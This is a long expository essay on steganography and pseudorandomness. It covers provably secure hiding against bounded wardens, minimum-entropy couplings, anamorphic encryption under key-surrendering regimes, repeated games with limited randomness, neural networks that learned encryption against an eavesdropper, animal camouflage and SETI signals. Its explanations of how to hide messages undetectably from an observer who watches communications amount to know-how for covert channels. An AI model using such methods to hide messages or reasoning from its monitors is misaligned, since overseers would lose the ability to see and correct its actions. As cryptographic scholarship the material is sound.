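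Alice can achieve this with the same source. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, describe a method that works even if she doesn't know how often the source emits a 1. She takes an ordinary string and splits it into pairs. Since the symbols are independent, 01 and 10 are equally probable, so she can swap one for the other without changing the statistics. She sends 01 to hide a 0 and 10 to hide a 1, and leaves the pairs 00 and 11 alone. If the ordinary string is 11 01 10 00 and the hidden bits are 1 and 0, she sends 11 10 01 00. Bob ignores the equal pairs and reads the hidden bits from the others.

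If a source emits 1 with probability 0.6, 48 per cent of pairs are unequal, so the 500 pairs in 1,000 symbols carry about 240 hidden bits. Longer blocks carry more hidden bits per symbol. A block of ten symbols with six 1s has 210 equally probable orderings, enough for more than seven bits. As the blocks grow, the rate approaches the Shannon entropy of the source, which is 0.971 bits per symbol. No perfectly secure system can exceed this rate, as *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) confirms for Cachin's model.

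The method has no key, so the warden can decode the pairs as easily as Bob can. But if Alice encrypted her message first, the warden gets random bits, as he would from an honest string. John von Neumann used the same procedure to get fair coin tosses from a biased coin. The only key Alice needs is the one that encrypts her message.

The method depends on knowing which strings are equally probable. Ryabko and Ryabko extend it to sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. English text is not such a source, and swapping two of its words often produces nonsense.

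### Wardens with limited computing power

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn replaced Cachin's unbounded warden with a bounded observer. They also allowed for the fact that real messages depend on earlier ones. In their model, a channel gives a probability distribution for the next document, conditional on everything that the sender has sent so far. The warden plays a game:

1. He draws as many ordinary documents from the channel as he likes, after any history he likes.
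2. He submits messages of his choice to a sealed box. The box either hides each message in a stegotext, using a random key, or ignores it and returns ordinary documents of the same length.
3. He guesses which kind of box it is.

A system is secure if no warden limited to polynomial time can distinguish the two boxes with more than a negligible advantage. The warden knows the method, the channel and even the hidden messages, and lacks only the key. He tries to tell whether there is a hidden message at all, whereas the attacker in the game for semantic security tries to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains.

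Hopper and colleagues proved that a simple, already known method meets this definition. Alice and Bob share the key to a pseudorandom function, which assigns a bit to every possible letter. To anyone without the key, these bits look like independent coin tosses. To hide a bit, Alice writes an ordinary letter and sends it if its assigned bit is the one she wants. Otherwise, she writes a second letter and sends that one, whatever its bit. When the two drafts differ, she conveys the right bit three times out of four, and an error-correcting code can correct the mistakes.

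If the assigned bits were random coin tosses, Alice would be choosing between two ordinary letters independently of their content, so the letters she sent would have exactly the same distribution as her ordinary ones. A warden who noticed any difference could therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. Conversely, a system that hides a message's existence also hides its content, so a secure system is also a cipher, and a cipher of this kind implies that one-way functions exist. Secure steganography in this sense is therefore possible if and only if one-way functions exist, as long as Alice can sample from the channel.

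In the 2009 journal version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove that this last condition is unavoidable, because if Alice's stegotexts pass for ordinary documents, she has a way of producing such documents. They also prove two limits on how much she can hide.

One limit on how much can be hidden comes from the cover's min-entropy, which is log₂(1/p) if the most likely document has probability p. Suppose that Alice's most likely letter has probability 1/1,024, so the min-entropy is ten bits, and that she tries to hide eleven bits in every letter. Bob must be able to tell 2,048 possible messages apart, so the most likely letter can stand for only one of them. Averaged over all the messages, it therefore appears at most once in 2,048 letters, half as often as it should. For at least one message, it must appear no more often than this average. A warden who can request that same hidden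 message repeatedly will eventually notice that the letter is too rare.

The other limit is the amount of work Alice must do. If she knows nothing about the channel except how to draw from it, with t drafts she can hide only about log₂ t bits in each document. Hiding ten bits in one letter takes about a thousand drafts, and hiding 20 takes about a million. Spreading ten bits over ten letters, with one bit in each, takes far fewer drafts.

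These proofs assume that Alice can draw independent samples from the channel, and Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions. A person who has just written a letter to her sister can't forget it and write another as if for the first time. If her second drafts tend to be shorter or stiffer than her first ones, the letters she sends will be too, and a warden could use this to detect that she is hiding messages.

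The warden can also disrupt hidden messages without detecting them, as the wartime censors did. If he can replace each of Alice's letters with a new, ordinary one, no hidden message survives. Hopper and colleagues show that Alice can still get a message through if the warden's changes are limited, for example to a small share of the text, and leave enough of the original recognisable.

### Couplings

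Drawing samples until one fits is wasteful if Alice knows the cover distribution exactly. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates two theorems about couplings, proved by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in 2023, that describe the best she can do. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution whose marginals are those two distributions, so neither quantity looks unusual on its own.

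In the running example, the quantities are a ciphertext bit, which is 1 half the time, and a cover symbol, which is 1 with probability 0.6. One coupling is:

| | Symbol 1 | Symbol 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext bit 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ciphertext bit 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

To use it, Alice sends a 1 whenever the ciphertext bit is 1. When the bit is 0, she sends a 0 four times out of five and a 1 otherwise. The warden sees 1s exactly 60 per cent of the time. Bob knows that if he receives a 0, the ciphertext bit is 0, and that if he receives a 1, the bit is 1 with probability 5/6.

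The first theorem is that a system is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the ciphertext and the cover. This is close to a restatement of Cachin's definition. The second is that, among perfectly secure systems, the one that conveys the most information uses a coupling with the lowest possible entropy. The reason is that

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

The ciphertext and the cover fix the first two terms, so the shared information is greatest when the joint entropy is smallest. The table shows a minimum-entropy coupling, whose joint entropy is about 1.36 bits, so each symbol conveys 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 ≈ 0.61 bits. If Alice chose symbols without looking at the ciphertext, the joint entropy would be 1.97 bits and Bob would learn nothing.

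Finding a minimum-entropy coupling is strongly NP-hard in general, according to *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025), but an approximate solution can be used instead. It makes the hidden message shorter but no easier to detect, because every coupling is perfectly secure.

The theorems assume that the warden only watches, that the ciphertext looks random to anyone without the key, and that Alice knows the cover distribution exactly. Human writers can't meet the last condition. Cachin told Quanta Magazine that a perfect simulation of human text isn't feasible, and Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, said that nobody will ever have the real model of a photograph. A program that draws its output from known probabilities does meet the condition, but, as Fridrich pointed out, the output must also be typical of what the warden sees.

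### How compressible a hidden message is

Two sources with the same distribution have the same entropy, and any compressor shortens their output by the same amount on average. A perfectly hidden message is therefore exactly as compressible as its cover. The table compares several ways for Alice to use 1,000 symbols of the source that emits 1 with probability 0.6. The last column gives the average length under the best code for someone without the key.

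| What Alice sends | Hidden information (bits) | Warden's evidence (bits) | Compressed length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary symbols | 0 | 0 | 971 |
| Ciphertext in every position | 1,000 | 29 | 1,000 |
| Ciphertext in a tenth of positions | about 100 | 0.3 | about 977 |
| Reordered pairs | 240 | 0 | 971 |
| Symbols chosen with the coupling above | 610 | 0 | 971 |

The warden's 29 bits of evidence against plain ciphertext are the same 29 bits that a compressor would save on an honest string. The warden can detect ciphertext here because it is too hard to compress. If the message were hidden in a source of coin tosses instead, any regularity in the stegotext would be suspicious.

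Steganography produces structure that matches its surroundings, rather than adding incompressible structure to the world as encryption does. A letter with a hidden message has the grammar, vocabulary and subject matter of any other letter, and a bounded observer who studies many such letters will learn English from them. Alice hides the message in her choice among letters she might equally well have written, and an outsider would attribute that choice to chance.

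Kolmogorov complexity can still distinguish stegotext from ordinary covertext if the key is short. Suppose Alice encrypts a long file of zeros with a 256-bit key and uses a coupling so that the ciphertext determines everything she sends. The key, the cipher and a program for the cover distribution then give a short description of her stegotext, while ordinary covertext of the same length has no such description. No efficient compressor can find the short description without the key. If Alice uses a one-time pad instead, stegotext and covertext have identical distributions, and so the same typical complexity.

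### Entropy to spare and a model of the cover

A cover can carry a hidden message only if the cover is partly unpredictable. If the warden lets Alice send only the sentence "I am well" once a week, her messages have zero entropy and she can't hide anything in the words. She might still hide something in the time of day she sends them, which is why Hopper and colleagues allow a document to include its timing.

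High entropy alone does not make a cover useful for hiding a substantial message. Ryabko and Ryabko construct a source that emits only a randomly chosen half of all n-bit strings, each with equal probability. Its entropy is n − 1 bits, one less than the maximum. But the chosen strings share no pattern, so the only way to recognise one is to look it up in a list, which has 2⁹⁹ entries when n is 100. Ryabko and Ryabko prove that any perfectly secure system that hides a fixed fraction of n bits in such a cover must have a Kolmogorov complexity that grows exponentially with n.

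They suspect that natural language and photographs present a similar difficulty, which would explain why it is so hard to hide a secret in a given text without making the text sound unnatural. Two people can agree beforehand that sending one letter means "yes" and sending another means "no", but a code for 20-bit messages would need about a million prepared letters.

A slightly wrong model of the cover source is safe only while Alice sends little. If she believes that the source emits 1 with probability 0.59 when the true figure is 0.6, she will match the wrong distribution perfectly. The warden gets a harmless 0.3 bits of evidence from 1,000 symbols, but 100,000 symbols give him 30 bits, enough to expose her. He can use this evidence only if his model is more accurate than hers, so for human covers, detection depends largely on who has the better model of ordinary behaviour. When neither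 side can write down a cover distribution, Cachin's measure can't be calculated. One alternative is the steganographic gap, which compares how useful a message is to readers who can and can't decode it.

### Hiding a message from someone who has the key

Encrypted messages are an excellent cover for hidden messages wherever encryption is legal. Ciphertext has a great deal of entropy, the encryption algorithm is an exact model of it, and hidden ciphertext doesn't stand out because everything around it looks random too. This case is hard because the warden may have the decryption key.

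Simmons described a version of it in his 1985 paper. The host country receives the decryption key in advance, decrypts each report, and finds the message it expected. But suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, which turn the same message into different ciphertexts that both decrypt to that message. The sender can then convey one extra bit by choosing which key to use. A receiver who knows both keys can read that bit, but the host misses it despite reading the whole message. This also makes forgery easier, because twice as many ciphertexts now count as genuine. If a random forgery had one chance in 65,536 of being accepted, it now has one in 32,768.

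Persiano, Phan and Yung extend this idea to standard public-key encryption under a dictator in *Anamorphic Encryption* (Eurocrypt 2022). They point out that cryptography has always relied on two non-mathematical assumptions: that the receiver can keep the private key secret, and that the sender can choose what to say. A dictator can use the law to violate both, by ordering citizens to surrender their keys and ordering a dissident to send a false statement to a newspaper.

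Anamorphic encryption lets people comply with such orders and still communicate secretly. In the first situation, the surrendered key decrypts the ciphertext to an innocent message, and a second key, which the dictator doesn't know exists, decrypts it to the secret one. In the second, the newspaper receives the false statement, but a human rights organisation that sees the same ciphertext can use its own key to read a hidden message saying that the statement is false.

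This is possible because secure public-key encryption is randomized, so each plaintext has a vast number of possible ciphertexts. As in the method with two drafts, the choice among them can carry information. Alice repeatedly encrypts the innocent message until a secret function she shares with Bob maps the ciphertext to the bits she wants to send. Hiding ten bits takes about a thousand attempts, which is impractical with handwritten letters but takes a computer at most a few seconds. The dictator can decrypt the result and will find nothing wrong, because it is a valid encryption of the innocent message.

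Anamorphic encryption differs from deniable encryption, an older technique in which the sender later invents false coin tosses to make a ciphertext appear to contain something harmless. Deniable encryption gives no protection against someone who dictates the message beforehand. Anamorphic encryption also differs from ordinary steganography because it relies on cryptosystems already in wide use. Persiano and colleagues argue that a dictator could ban a new system as soon as it appeared, and that a steganographic one would be hard to deploy on a large scale.

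Persiano and colleagues offer their work as a technical demonstration that it is futile for governments to demand keys. It does show that a key can decrypt a message correctly without ruling out a second, hidden message. But a dictator could also choose both the message and the randomness used to encrypt it, which, as they acknowledge, would fix the ciphertext and leave the sender no freedom to hide anything. He can't simply forbid randomness, because public-key encryption isn't secure without it. To close the hidden channel completely, he would have to control the device that encrypts the messages.

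## Why agents make things that look random

Encryption requires exchanging keys, obfuscation slows programs, and steganography can mean discarding a thousand drafts. People accept these drawbacks mainly to keep secrets from rivals, to be unpredictable in a conflict, or to stop others from forging their messages. (Compression also makes signals look like noise, but only as a by-product of saving space.) In all three cases, the agent wants one thing to be unpredictable to some people and something else to stay predictable, often to different people.

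### Secrecy, surprise and proof against forgery

A company encrypts its payroll so that competitors can learn nothing from the file but its own accountants can still recover every figure exactly. The encryption hides the payroll's regularity only from people who don't have the key.

A tax office might audit returns at random so that taxpayers can't predict which ones it will check, since those who knew they were safe could cheat. The office has no message to hide, and it can announce that it checks two per cent of returns as long as it keeps the selection secret. In a penalty kick, only the kicker needs to know where the ball will go, and he may not decide until the last moment.

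A bank may not care who reads a payment order, but it has to know that the customer sent it. The customer can attach a tag, a short string computed from the order and a key shared with the bank. The bank recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. Without the key, a forger should find the tag for a new order as hard to predict as coin tosses, so a guess at a 32-bit tag succeeds about once in four billion attempts. The order itself stays readable. The test-ban equipment that Simmons described needed the same protection.

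### Matching pennies

Game theorists study unpredictability in conflict with a game called matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins a penny if the choices are the same and loses one if they differ. If she knows that her opponent plays heads with probability p > 1/2, she can play heads every time and expect to win p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies a round. An opponent who plays heads 60 per cent of the time therefore loses a fifth of a penny a round on average. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose as if tossing a fair coin.

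Playing n rounds of matching pennies completely at random takes n coin tosses per player. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) asked what happens to a player who has fewer tosses. They assume, as cryptographers do, that the opponent knows the player's whole strategy but not the results of the tosses.

Suppose the player tosses k coins before the game and computes all his moves from them. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list all 2ᵏ possible results. Before each round she works out what the player would do under each result that fits his moves so far, and she bets on the majority. If a fraction p of the remaining results agree with the majority, she expects to win 2p − 1 pennies. She also learns something from seeing the move, because she can cross off every result that would have led to the other one. On average this gives her h(p)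 bits of information about the coins, where h(p) is the Shannon entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The two gains always add up to at least one:

(2p − 1) + h(p) ≥ 1.

When the remaining results split evenly, she expects to win nothing but learns one bit. When they all agree, she learns nothing but is certain to win a penny. When they split three to one, she expects to win half a penny and learn about 0.81 bits. Over n rounds, her expected winnings in pennies plus the information she expects to learn in bits add up to at least n. The player tossed only k coins, so she can learn at most k bits and expects to win at least n − k pennies.

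Against a player who generates 1,000 moves from a 128-bit seed, she expects to finish at least 872 pennies ahead. If the generator is good, she roughly breaks even for the first 128 rounds, while each move halves the number of possible seeds, and then wins almost every round. The 128 rounds correspond to the unicity distance of a cipher.

In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can raise his or her average winnings by more than some small amount γ by changing strategy alone. Budinich and Fortnow also show that such an equilibrium exists in a game of n rounds if and only if both players have at least (1 − γ)n coins. With 900 coins each for 1,000 rounds, for example, they can play at random until the coins run out. One then plays heads every time while the other alternates between heads and tails. Either could win all of the last 100 rounds by exploiting the other's pattern, but that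 would add only a tenth of a penny a round over the whole game.

A player can play forever with a limited number of coin flips if later rounds matter less. If each round's stake is one per cent smaller than the last, a player who flips one coin per round can stop flipping after 917 rounds. Even an opponent who wins every round after that gains less than a hundredth of the first stake in total.

### Opponents with limited computing power

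A player can beat an opponent who uses a short seed by counting how many of the remaining seeds lead to heads, but this counting is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if both players are limited to polynomial time and one-way functions exist, each player needs a seed of only n^δ coin flips for a game of n rounds, for any δ above zero, once n is large enough. With δ = 1/2, a game of a million rounds would take 1,000 flips. The amount either player could gain by changing strategy shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

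The proof uses the opponent as a test for randomness. If she could expect a noticeable profit against moves from a pseudorandom generator, she would have to win some round noticeably more than half the time. Against real coin tosses she would win that round exactly half the time, so her success would distinguish the generator's output from real coin tosses.

Even a seed of a few times log n coin flips can be enough if the player may compute for longer than his opponent and a further assumption about hard problems holds. There are then only polynomially many seeds, but an opponent with a fixed time limit, such as n³ steps, can't search them all if there are more than n³.

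*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends these results to every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a single round takes β bits of randomness to play safely, n rounds take at least βn bits against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Each round of rock-paper-scissors takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 1,000 rounds take about 1,585. These are bits of Shannon entropy, not coin tosses, so the limit also applies to players who toss biased coins.

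They also show that an efficient opponent can exploit a bounded player who has too few random bits if one-way functions don't exist, not even functions that are hard to invert only for infinitely many input lengths. This holds for any such game in which no single move is always at least as good as the others, when the player's random bits become a vanishing fraction of the number of rounds as the game gets longer. The opponent can then gain a noticeable advantage, meaning at least 1/n^c a round for some constant c. She uses a learning algorithm that Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum designed for the same problem in impersonation, where an adversary watches someone prove their identity repeatedly until she can predict their next response. The opponent plays safely until the algorithm predicts the player's next move well, then plays her best reply to it.

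The proof guarantees the opponent a profit in only one round, so the guaranteed average over n rounds is just a constant divided by n. An opponent with unlimited computing power can win a fixed amount in every round, but Hubáček and colleagues left open whether an efficient opponent could too.

### Neural networks that learned to hide messages

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, tested whether competition alone could lead neural networks to encrypt. They trained three small networks, Alice, Bob and Eve, without giving them a cipher. Alice received a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key and produced 16 numbers as a ciphertext. Bob received the ciphertext and the key, Eve received only the ciphertext, and both tried to reconstruct the message. Training adjusted Alice and Bob to reduce Bob's errors and to bring Eve's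 as close as possible to eight wrong bits out of 16, the average for random guessing. A target of 16 wrong bits would have failed, because Eve could then recover the message by flipping every bit of her answer.

Training alternated between the two sides, and Eve got two rounds for every one that Alice and Bob got. In one successful run, Bob learned to read the messages and Eve gradually improved too. After about 10,000 steps, Alice and Bob changed their method, and Eve's errors rose again.

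Six of the 20 runs failed outright. For each of the other 14, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch. The best Eve in each run got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, averaging 6.1. Half of the 20 runs succeeded by a standard that the researchers called somewhat arbitrary, which required Eve to get at least six bits wrong and Bob almost none.

These results fall well short of encryption as cryptographers define it. The key was random and as long as the message, so a one-time pad would have been perfectly secure and left any Eve with eight wrong bits on average. Bruce Schneier, in *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt* (2016), wrote that the algorithm "isn't any good" and cited his own rule that anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break. Eve was also a weak opponent because she saw only ciphertext. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021), a critique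 of another neural-network scheme, points out that cryptographers have considered ciphertext-only attacks an unrealistically weak test for decades.

In a second experiment, the networks learned what to hide. Alice received three related quantities and had to publish an estimate of a fourth without revealing one of the three. After training, Eve could estimate the protected quantity no better than a network given only its overall distribution. Bob used the key to estimate the fourth quantity more accurately than the public estimate did.

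In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) used a network simple enough that they could read the cipher it had learned. They varied the opponent and counted how often the network learned the one-time pad with keys of 4, 8 and 16 bits.

| Opponent | Networks trained | Communicated without errors | Learned the one-time pad |
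|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Eve sees only the ciphertext | 60 | 49 | 4 |
| Eve chooses two messages and guesses which one Alice encrypted | 60 | 59 | 58 |

One network trained without an opponent swapped two pairs of bits in the message and ignored the key. With the original Eve, a typical fault was combining two message bits with the same key bit, which reveals whether the two bits are equal, as reusing a one-time pad does. But the messages were random, so knowing this didn't improve Eve's score. If she guessed that two equal bits were both 1, she got both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so training never penalised the leak. The third opponent plays a version of the game that defines semantic security, and this kind of leak lets her win it.

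The result depends on a favourable design, because Coutinho and colleagues built the network so that it could easily learn to combine bits with ⊕. They left open whether a network could learn to protect a long message with a short key. *Transformers* (2024), which proposes a faster network for the same purpose, still lists correcting transmission errors and achieving one-time-pad encryption among the approach's challenges. The 2016 experiment is now old, and an AI agent that can write code doesn't need to invent a cipher when it can call a standard one. But the experiments show that networks with no concept of secrecy will start to use a key once training rewards them for defeating an eavesdropper, and that the strength of the cipher depends on the strength of the eavesdropper.

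### Erratic escape and camouflage

Animals can help test how much agency it takes to make something look random. In the early 1960s, the zoologist Kenneth Roeder played ultrasonic pulses like those of a hunting bat to wild moths. Moths far from the loudspeaker turned and flew directly away, while those close to it dived, looped or tumbled unpredictably. A distant moth may escape before the bat detects it. A nearby moth can't outfly the bat, but unpredictable flight can help it escape because the bat intercepts prey by anticipating where it will be. Biologists call such behaviour protean, after the Greek sea god Proteus, who changed shape to avoid capture.

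The randomness can be modest. Paolo Domenici and colleagues reported in 2008 that startled cockroaches tend to run at about 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees from the threat. A choice among four directions carries at most two bits, but it stops a predator from aiming at one spot. All four directions lead away from the threat or across its path, so the predator can still predict that the cockroach won't run towards it.

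Neither insect has to understand what a predictor is. If predators catch the animals whose escapes they can anticipate, natural selection favours those that are harder to predict. Camouflage requires even less of the animal, since a moth with the right wing pattern only has to sit still. The moth faces the same problem as a steganographer, except that it has no message to hide. The bark supplies the cover distribution and the bird is the warden, so the wing has to look as regular as the bark around it rather than as random as possible.

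Competition can add randomness across a population. Alan Bond and Alan Kamil trained blue jays to hunt for digital moths on a screen, and a computer bred new moths from those the jays overlooked. In results published in 2002, the moths became harder to find and more varied over the generations. A jay that has learned to find one pattern tends to miss others, so a rare pattern is safer than a common one.

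Neither behaviour involves a key. The state of a moth's nervous system just before it swerves may work like a seed, since someone who knew it could perhaps predict the flight, but no other moth has a copy or any use for one. Camouflage has no intended reader. Some animals do signal privately to their own kind. For example, male northern swordtail fish have ultraviolet markings that females see well and a major predator sees poorly. This resembles a secret method more than a secret key, because a predator that evolved better ultraviolet vision could read every male's signals.

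The closest parallel to a key is the egg pattern that the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird, uses to detect forgeries. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in prinia nests, and the female prinia throws out eggs that don't match her own. Each female lays eggs with much the same colour and markings throughout her life, but the eggs of different females vary enormously, so her pattern is predictable to her and hard for the cuckoo finch to match. Unlike a key, the pattern isn't secret, because any visitor to the nest can see it. The cuckoo finch fails because it can't change the appearance of its own eggs.

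Selection by a predictor is therefore enough to make agents look unpredictable. It is harder for them to make something that a chosen partner can read but rivals can't, because both partners have to store the same secret and use it in the same way.

### Rivalry, cooperation and transparency

Agents without a human history of war can also have reason to make things that look random. The theorems on repeated games apply wherever two sides have conflicting interests and one can profit by predicting the other, which is true of bats and moths, tax offices and taxpayers, and the networks called Alice and Eve. People are rather poor at producing random sequences unaided, as Hubáček and colleagues note, which is one reason they use coins and computers.

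Players can need randomness even when their interests aren't completely opposed. Hubáček and colleagues describe a version of matching pennies in which one player's gain isn't always the other's loss, and each player also has a safe move that guarantees zero. No equilibrium of a single round gives either player more than zero, so neither loses anything by exploiting a pattern in the other's moves. Each still needs at least n random bits for n rounds.

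Players need almost no randomness when they can do better by cooperating. In another version of the game, both get three points a round if they cooperate. A player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets six points, but the other can then punish him by holding him to −3 or less in every remaining round. Cheating before the last round therefore gains three points once and loses at least three through punishment, so both players can cooperate until the last round and toss a coin only then. Each player needs one random bit, however long the game lasts.

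If their interests coincide completely, they don't need even that bit. Two players who both want their pennies to match can agree to always play heads. Such agents also have no forgers to guard against, so they can replace a tag that depends on a key with a check digit that catches copying errors. Randomness may still have other uses. For example, two radios that interfere with each other by transmitting at the same time can each wait a random time before trying again, but they have no reason to keep the waiting times secret.

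Full transparency also removes the motive, but it does so by making randomness useless while the conflict remains. An opponent who sees the result of each coin toss before the player moves can win every round. The transparency has to be complete, though. In the game that Budinich and Fortnow analyse, the opponent knows the player's program and sees all his past moves. The player can still remain unpredictable by hiding only a short seed, if one-way functions exist and the opponent's computing power is limited.

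## Noise-like signals without a secret, and apparent randomness in nature

Agents with nothing to hide can also produce signals that look random. A sender who wants to convey as much information as possible with limited energy has to remove every pattern a stranger might recognise. Natural processes produce noise too, so an astronomer who records noise from a distant star can't tell from its randomness whether anyone is transmitting.

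### The most efficient signal

In *The Physical Limits of Communication* (written in 1999, published in 2004), Lachmann, Newman and Moore asked what the most efficient possible radio message would look like. Shannon's formula for entropy has the same form as the one in thermodynamics, so finding the signal that carries the most information for a given average energy is the same problem as finding the radiation with the most entropy for that energy. Physicists already knew that the answer is black-body radiation, the glow that a perfectly absorbing object gives off because of its temperature.

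A single frequency shows how this works. Suppose a sender can put any number of photons into each pulse but can afford only one per pulse on average. Sending zero or two photons equally often conveys one bit a pulse, and sending zero, one or two equally often conveys about 1.58. The best choice is to leave half the pulses empty, put one photon in a quarter of them, two in an eighth, and so on, which conveys two bits a pulse. A hot object emits photons in exactly these proportions. If each photon has energy ε, and T is the temperature measured in units of energy, the average number of photons is

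1 / (e^(ε/T) − 1),

which equals one when T = ε / ln 2. Applying the same reasoning to every frequency gives the black-body spectrum.

To turn this into a limit on communication, Lachmann and his co-authors imagine a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls. The sender assigns each possible message to a different state of the light inside, sets up the state for the chosen message, and opens one end so that the light escapes towards the receiver. The escaping light carries enough information to reconstruct the original state. No other signal from a tube of that size could carry more information for the same average energy, because running such a signal backwards in time would trap more information in the tube than the maximum allows.

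A one-watt signal could carry up to 1.61 × 10²¹ bits a second between a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, placed a metre apart. To someone who didn't know the encoding, the signal would look like the glow of an object at about 86 kelvin, or −187 °C.

That rate requires a receiver that can measure the direction or position of every photon. Most receivers record only a photon's energy, arrival time and perhaps polarisation, which limits a one-watt signal to 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. The most efficient signal for such receivers has the spectrum of a black body in one-dimensional space, as does the most efficient broadcast to receivers in unknown places. A stranger could easily distinguish this spectrum from that of an ordinary black body. At frequencies far below the peak, halving the frequency cuts an ordinary black body's intensity to a quarter but leaves the one-dimensional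 intensity almost unchanged. A broadcast with no detectable pattern could therefore still look different from a star.

The sender uses no secret key, and anyone who learns which state stands for which message can read the signal. But knowing the code would not show that there was a sender. Every state of the light stands for some message, and a black body produces the states with the same probabilities as the sender, so decoding its light would give equally plausible messages. Pseudorandom encodings have the same property. Lachmann and colleagues call their argument only a thought experiment because they derive the limit without showing how to reach it.

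### Looking for alien signals

People who search for alien technology mostly look for signals that would be easy to notice. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) explains that a sender can concentrate a signal into a very short time or a very narrow range of frequencies, where a modest amount of energy can outshine a star. Atoms in a naturally occurring gas move at different speeds, which spreads out the frequencies of their light, so a spectral line narrower than this spread must come from technology.

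Such a beacon may need to carry only a few bits. *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2021) treats the search as a yes-or-no question and calculates that a signal meant only to be detected takes much less power than one meant to communicate. The black-body argument applies to senders who already have a receiver and want to send it a lot of data.

Even those senders' signals might not look natural. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) accepts the argument only for an observer who doesn't know the code and for light that nothing absorbs on the way. An economical sender would avoid frequencies at which interstellar space is less transparent. Almost no luminous object in the sky is a perfect black body, so a perfect black-body spectrum would stand out. A signal at wavelengths of about a nanometre would correspond to a temperature of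 about three million kelvin, hotter than the surface of any star. In steganographic terms, an efficient sender matches an ideal distribution rather than the cover distribution, which is what the sky actually contains.

*A new class of SETI beacons that contain information* (2012) explains that most natural radio emission comes from a great many independent sources, and that their sum within a narrow band looks like Gaussian noise. Some artificial signals also look like noise, but a suitable algorithm could still tell those that spread a message over a wide band from noise.

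The most recent survey of the field, by Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, gives a central place to anomaly detection, the search for anything that differs from known natural phenomena. This approach requires few guesses about what aliens would want to say, but it can't detect a signal that looks like its natural background. The survey also covers unintended traces, such as large structures around stars, which might reveal a civilisation whose transmissions were mistaken for noise. Vidal and colleagues warn that the proposals they collect range from mature to speculative.

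Compressed messages might still be detectable if real senders compress them imperfectly. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016), in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox*, point out that no program can find the shortest description of every string, and conjecture that practical compression leaves patterns that natural signals lack. They suggest several tests, including one that measures how far a sequence departs from its expected distribution. To try it, they mixed random numbers with a regular sequence in varying proportions, generating 100 sequences of 10,000 numbers for each proportion. The test results changed with the proportions, but they did not run the test on compressed messages.

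The conjecture is also weaker than it sounds, because the limit on finding shortest descriptions applies to arbitrary strings. A sender who knows the statistics of her own messages can use a code within one bit of Shannon's optimum. She could also hide any remaining patterns by combining the message with the output of a pseudorandom generator, if the receiver has the seed. The seed would be a key, even if she only wanted to make the signal more uniform.

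A message is easier for strangers to decode when its sender wants them to understand it. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a picture of 1,679 bits into space. That number is the product of the primes 23 and 73, a hint that the bits belong in a grid of 73 rows and 23 columns. Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, recovered the layout without using the hint. They arranged the bits in grids of many different widths and estimated the complexity of each. Most arrangements looked random, but the estimate dropped sharply at the correct width. The drop was still visible when they replaced three per cent of the bits with random ones, but it disappeared when they replaced more. When they first enlarged the picture sixfold in each direction, which adds redundancy, the drop remained visible under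 much heavier noise.

The method assumes that the message is compressible and that the sender isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the bits were optimally compressed or encrypted, all the grids would look equally random. Strangers need redundancy to recognise the right layout, just as codebreakers need it to recognise the right key.

### Chaos and pseudorandomness

A chaotic system follows definite rules, but small errors in measuring its state grow exponentially. Its detailed behavior therefore can't be predicted far ahead, though its statistics can. Forecasters can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next summer, but they know that summer will be warmer on average than winter.

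Finzi and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, a set of three simple equations. Errors in this system grow by a factor of e about every 1.1 units of time, so an observer loses about 1.3 bits of information about the system's position per unit of time. If she recorded each coordinate to ten bits, her forecast would be almost worthless after about eight units.

They trained a language model to predict the state about 33 time units ahead, by which point a tiny error would have grown by a factor of about ten trillion. Giving the model the starting state did not improve its predictions. But the points it generated reproduced the butterfly shape fairly well. It had learned where the system spends its time, which is hard to see from the equations without long simulations.

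The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has no such shape. Without the seed, a bounded observer can learn only that all outcomes look equally likely. Both sources produce unpredictable detail, which time-bounded entropy measures, but only the chaotic one also produces structure the observer can learn, which epiplexity measures.

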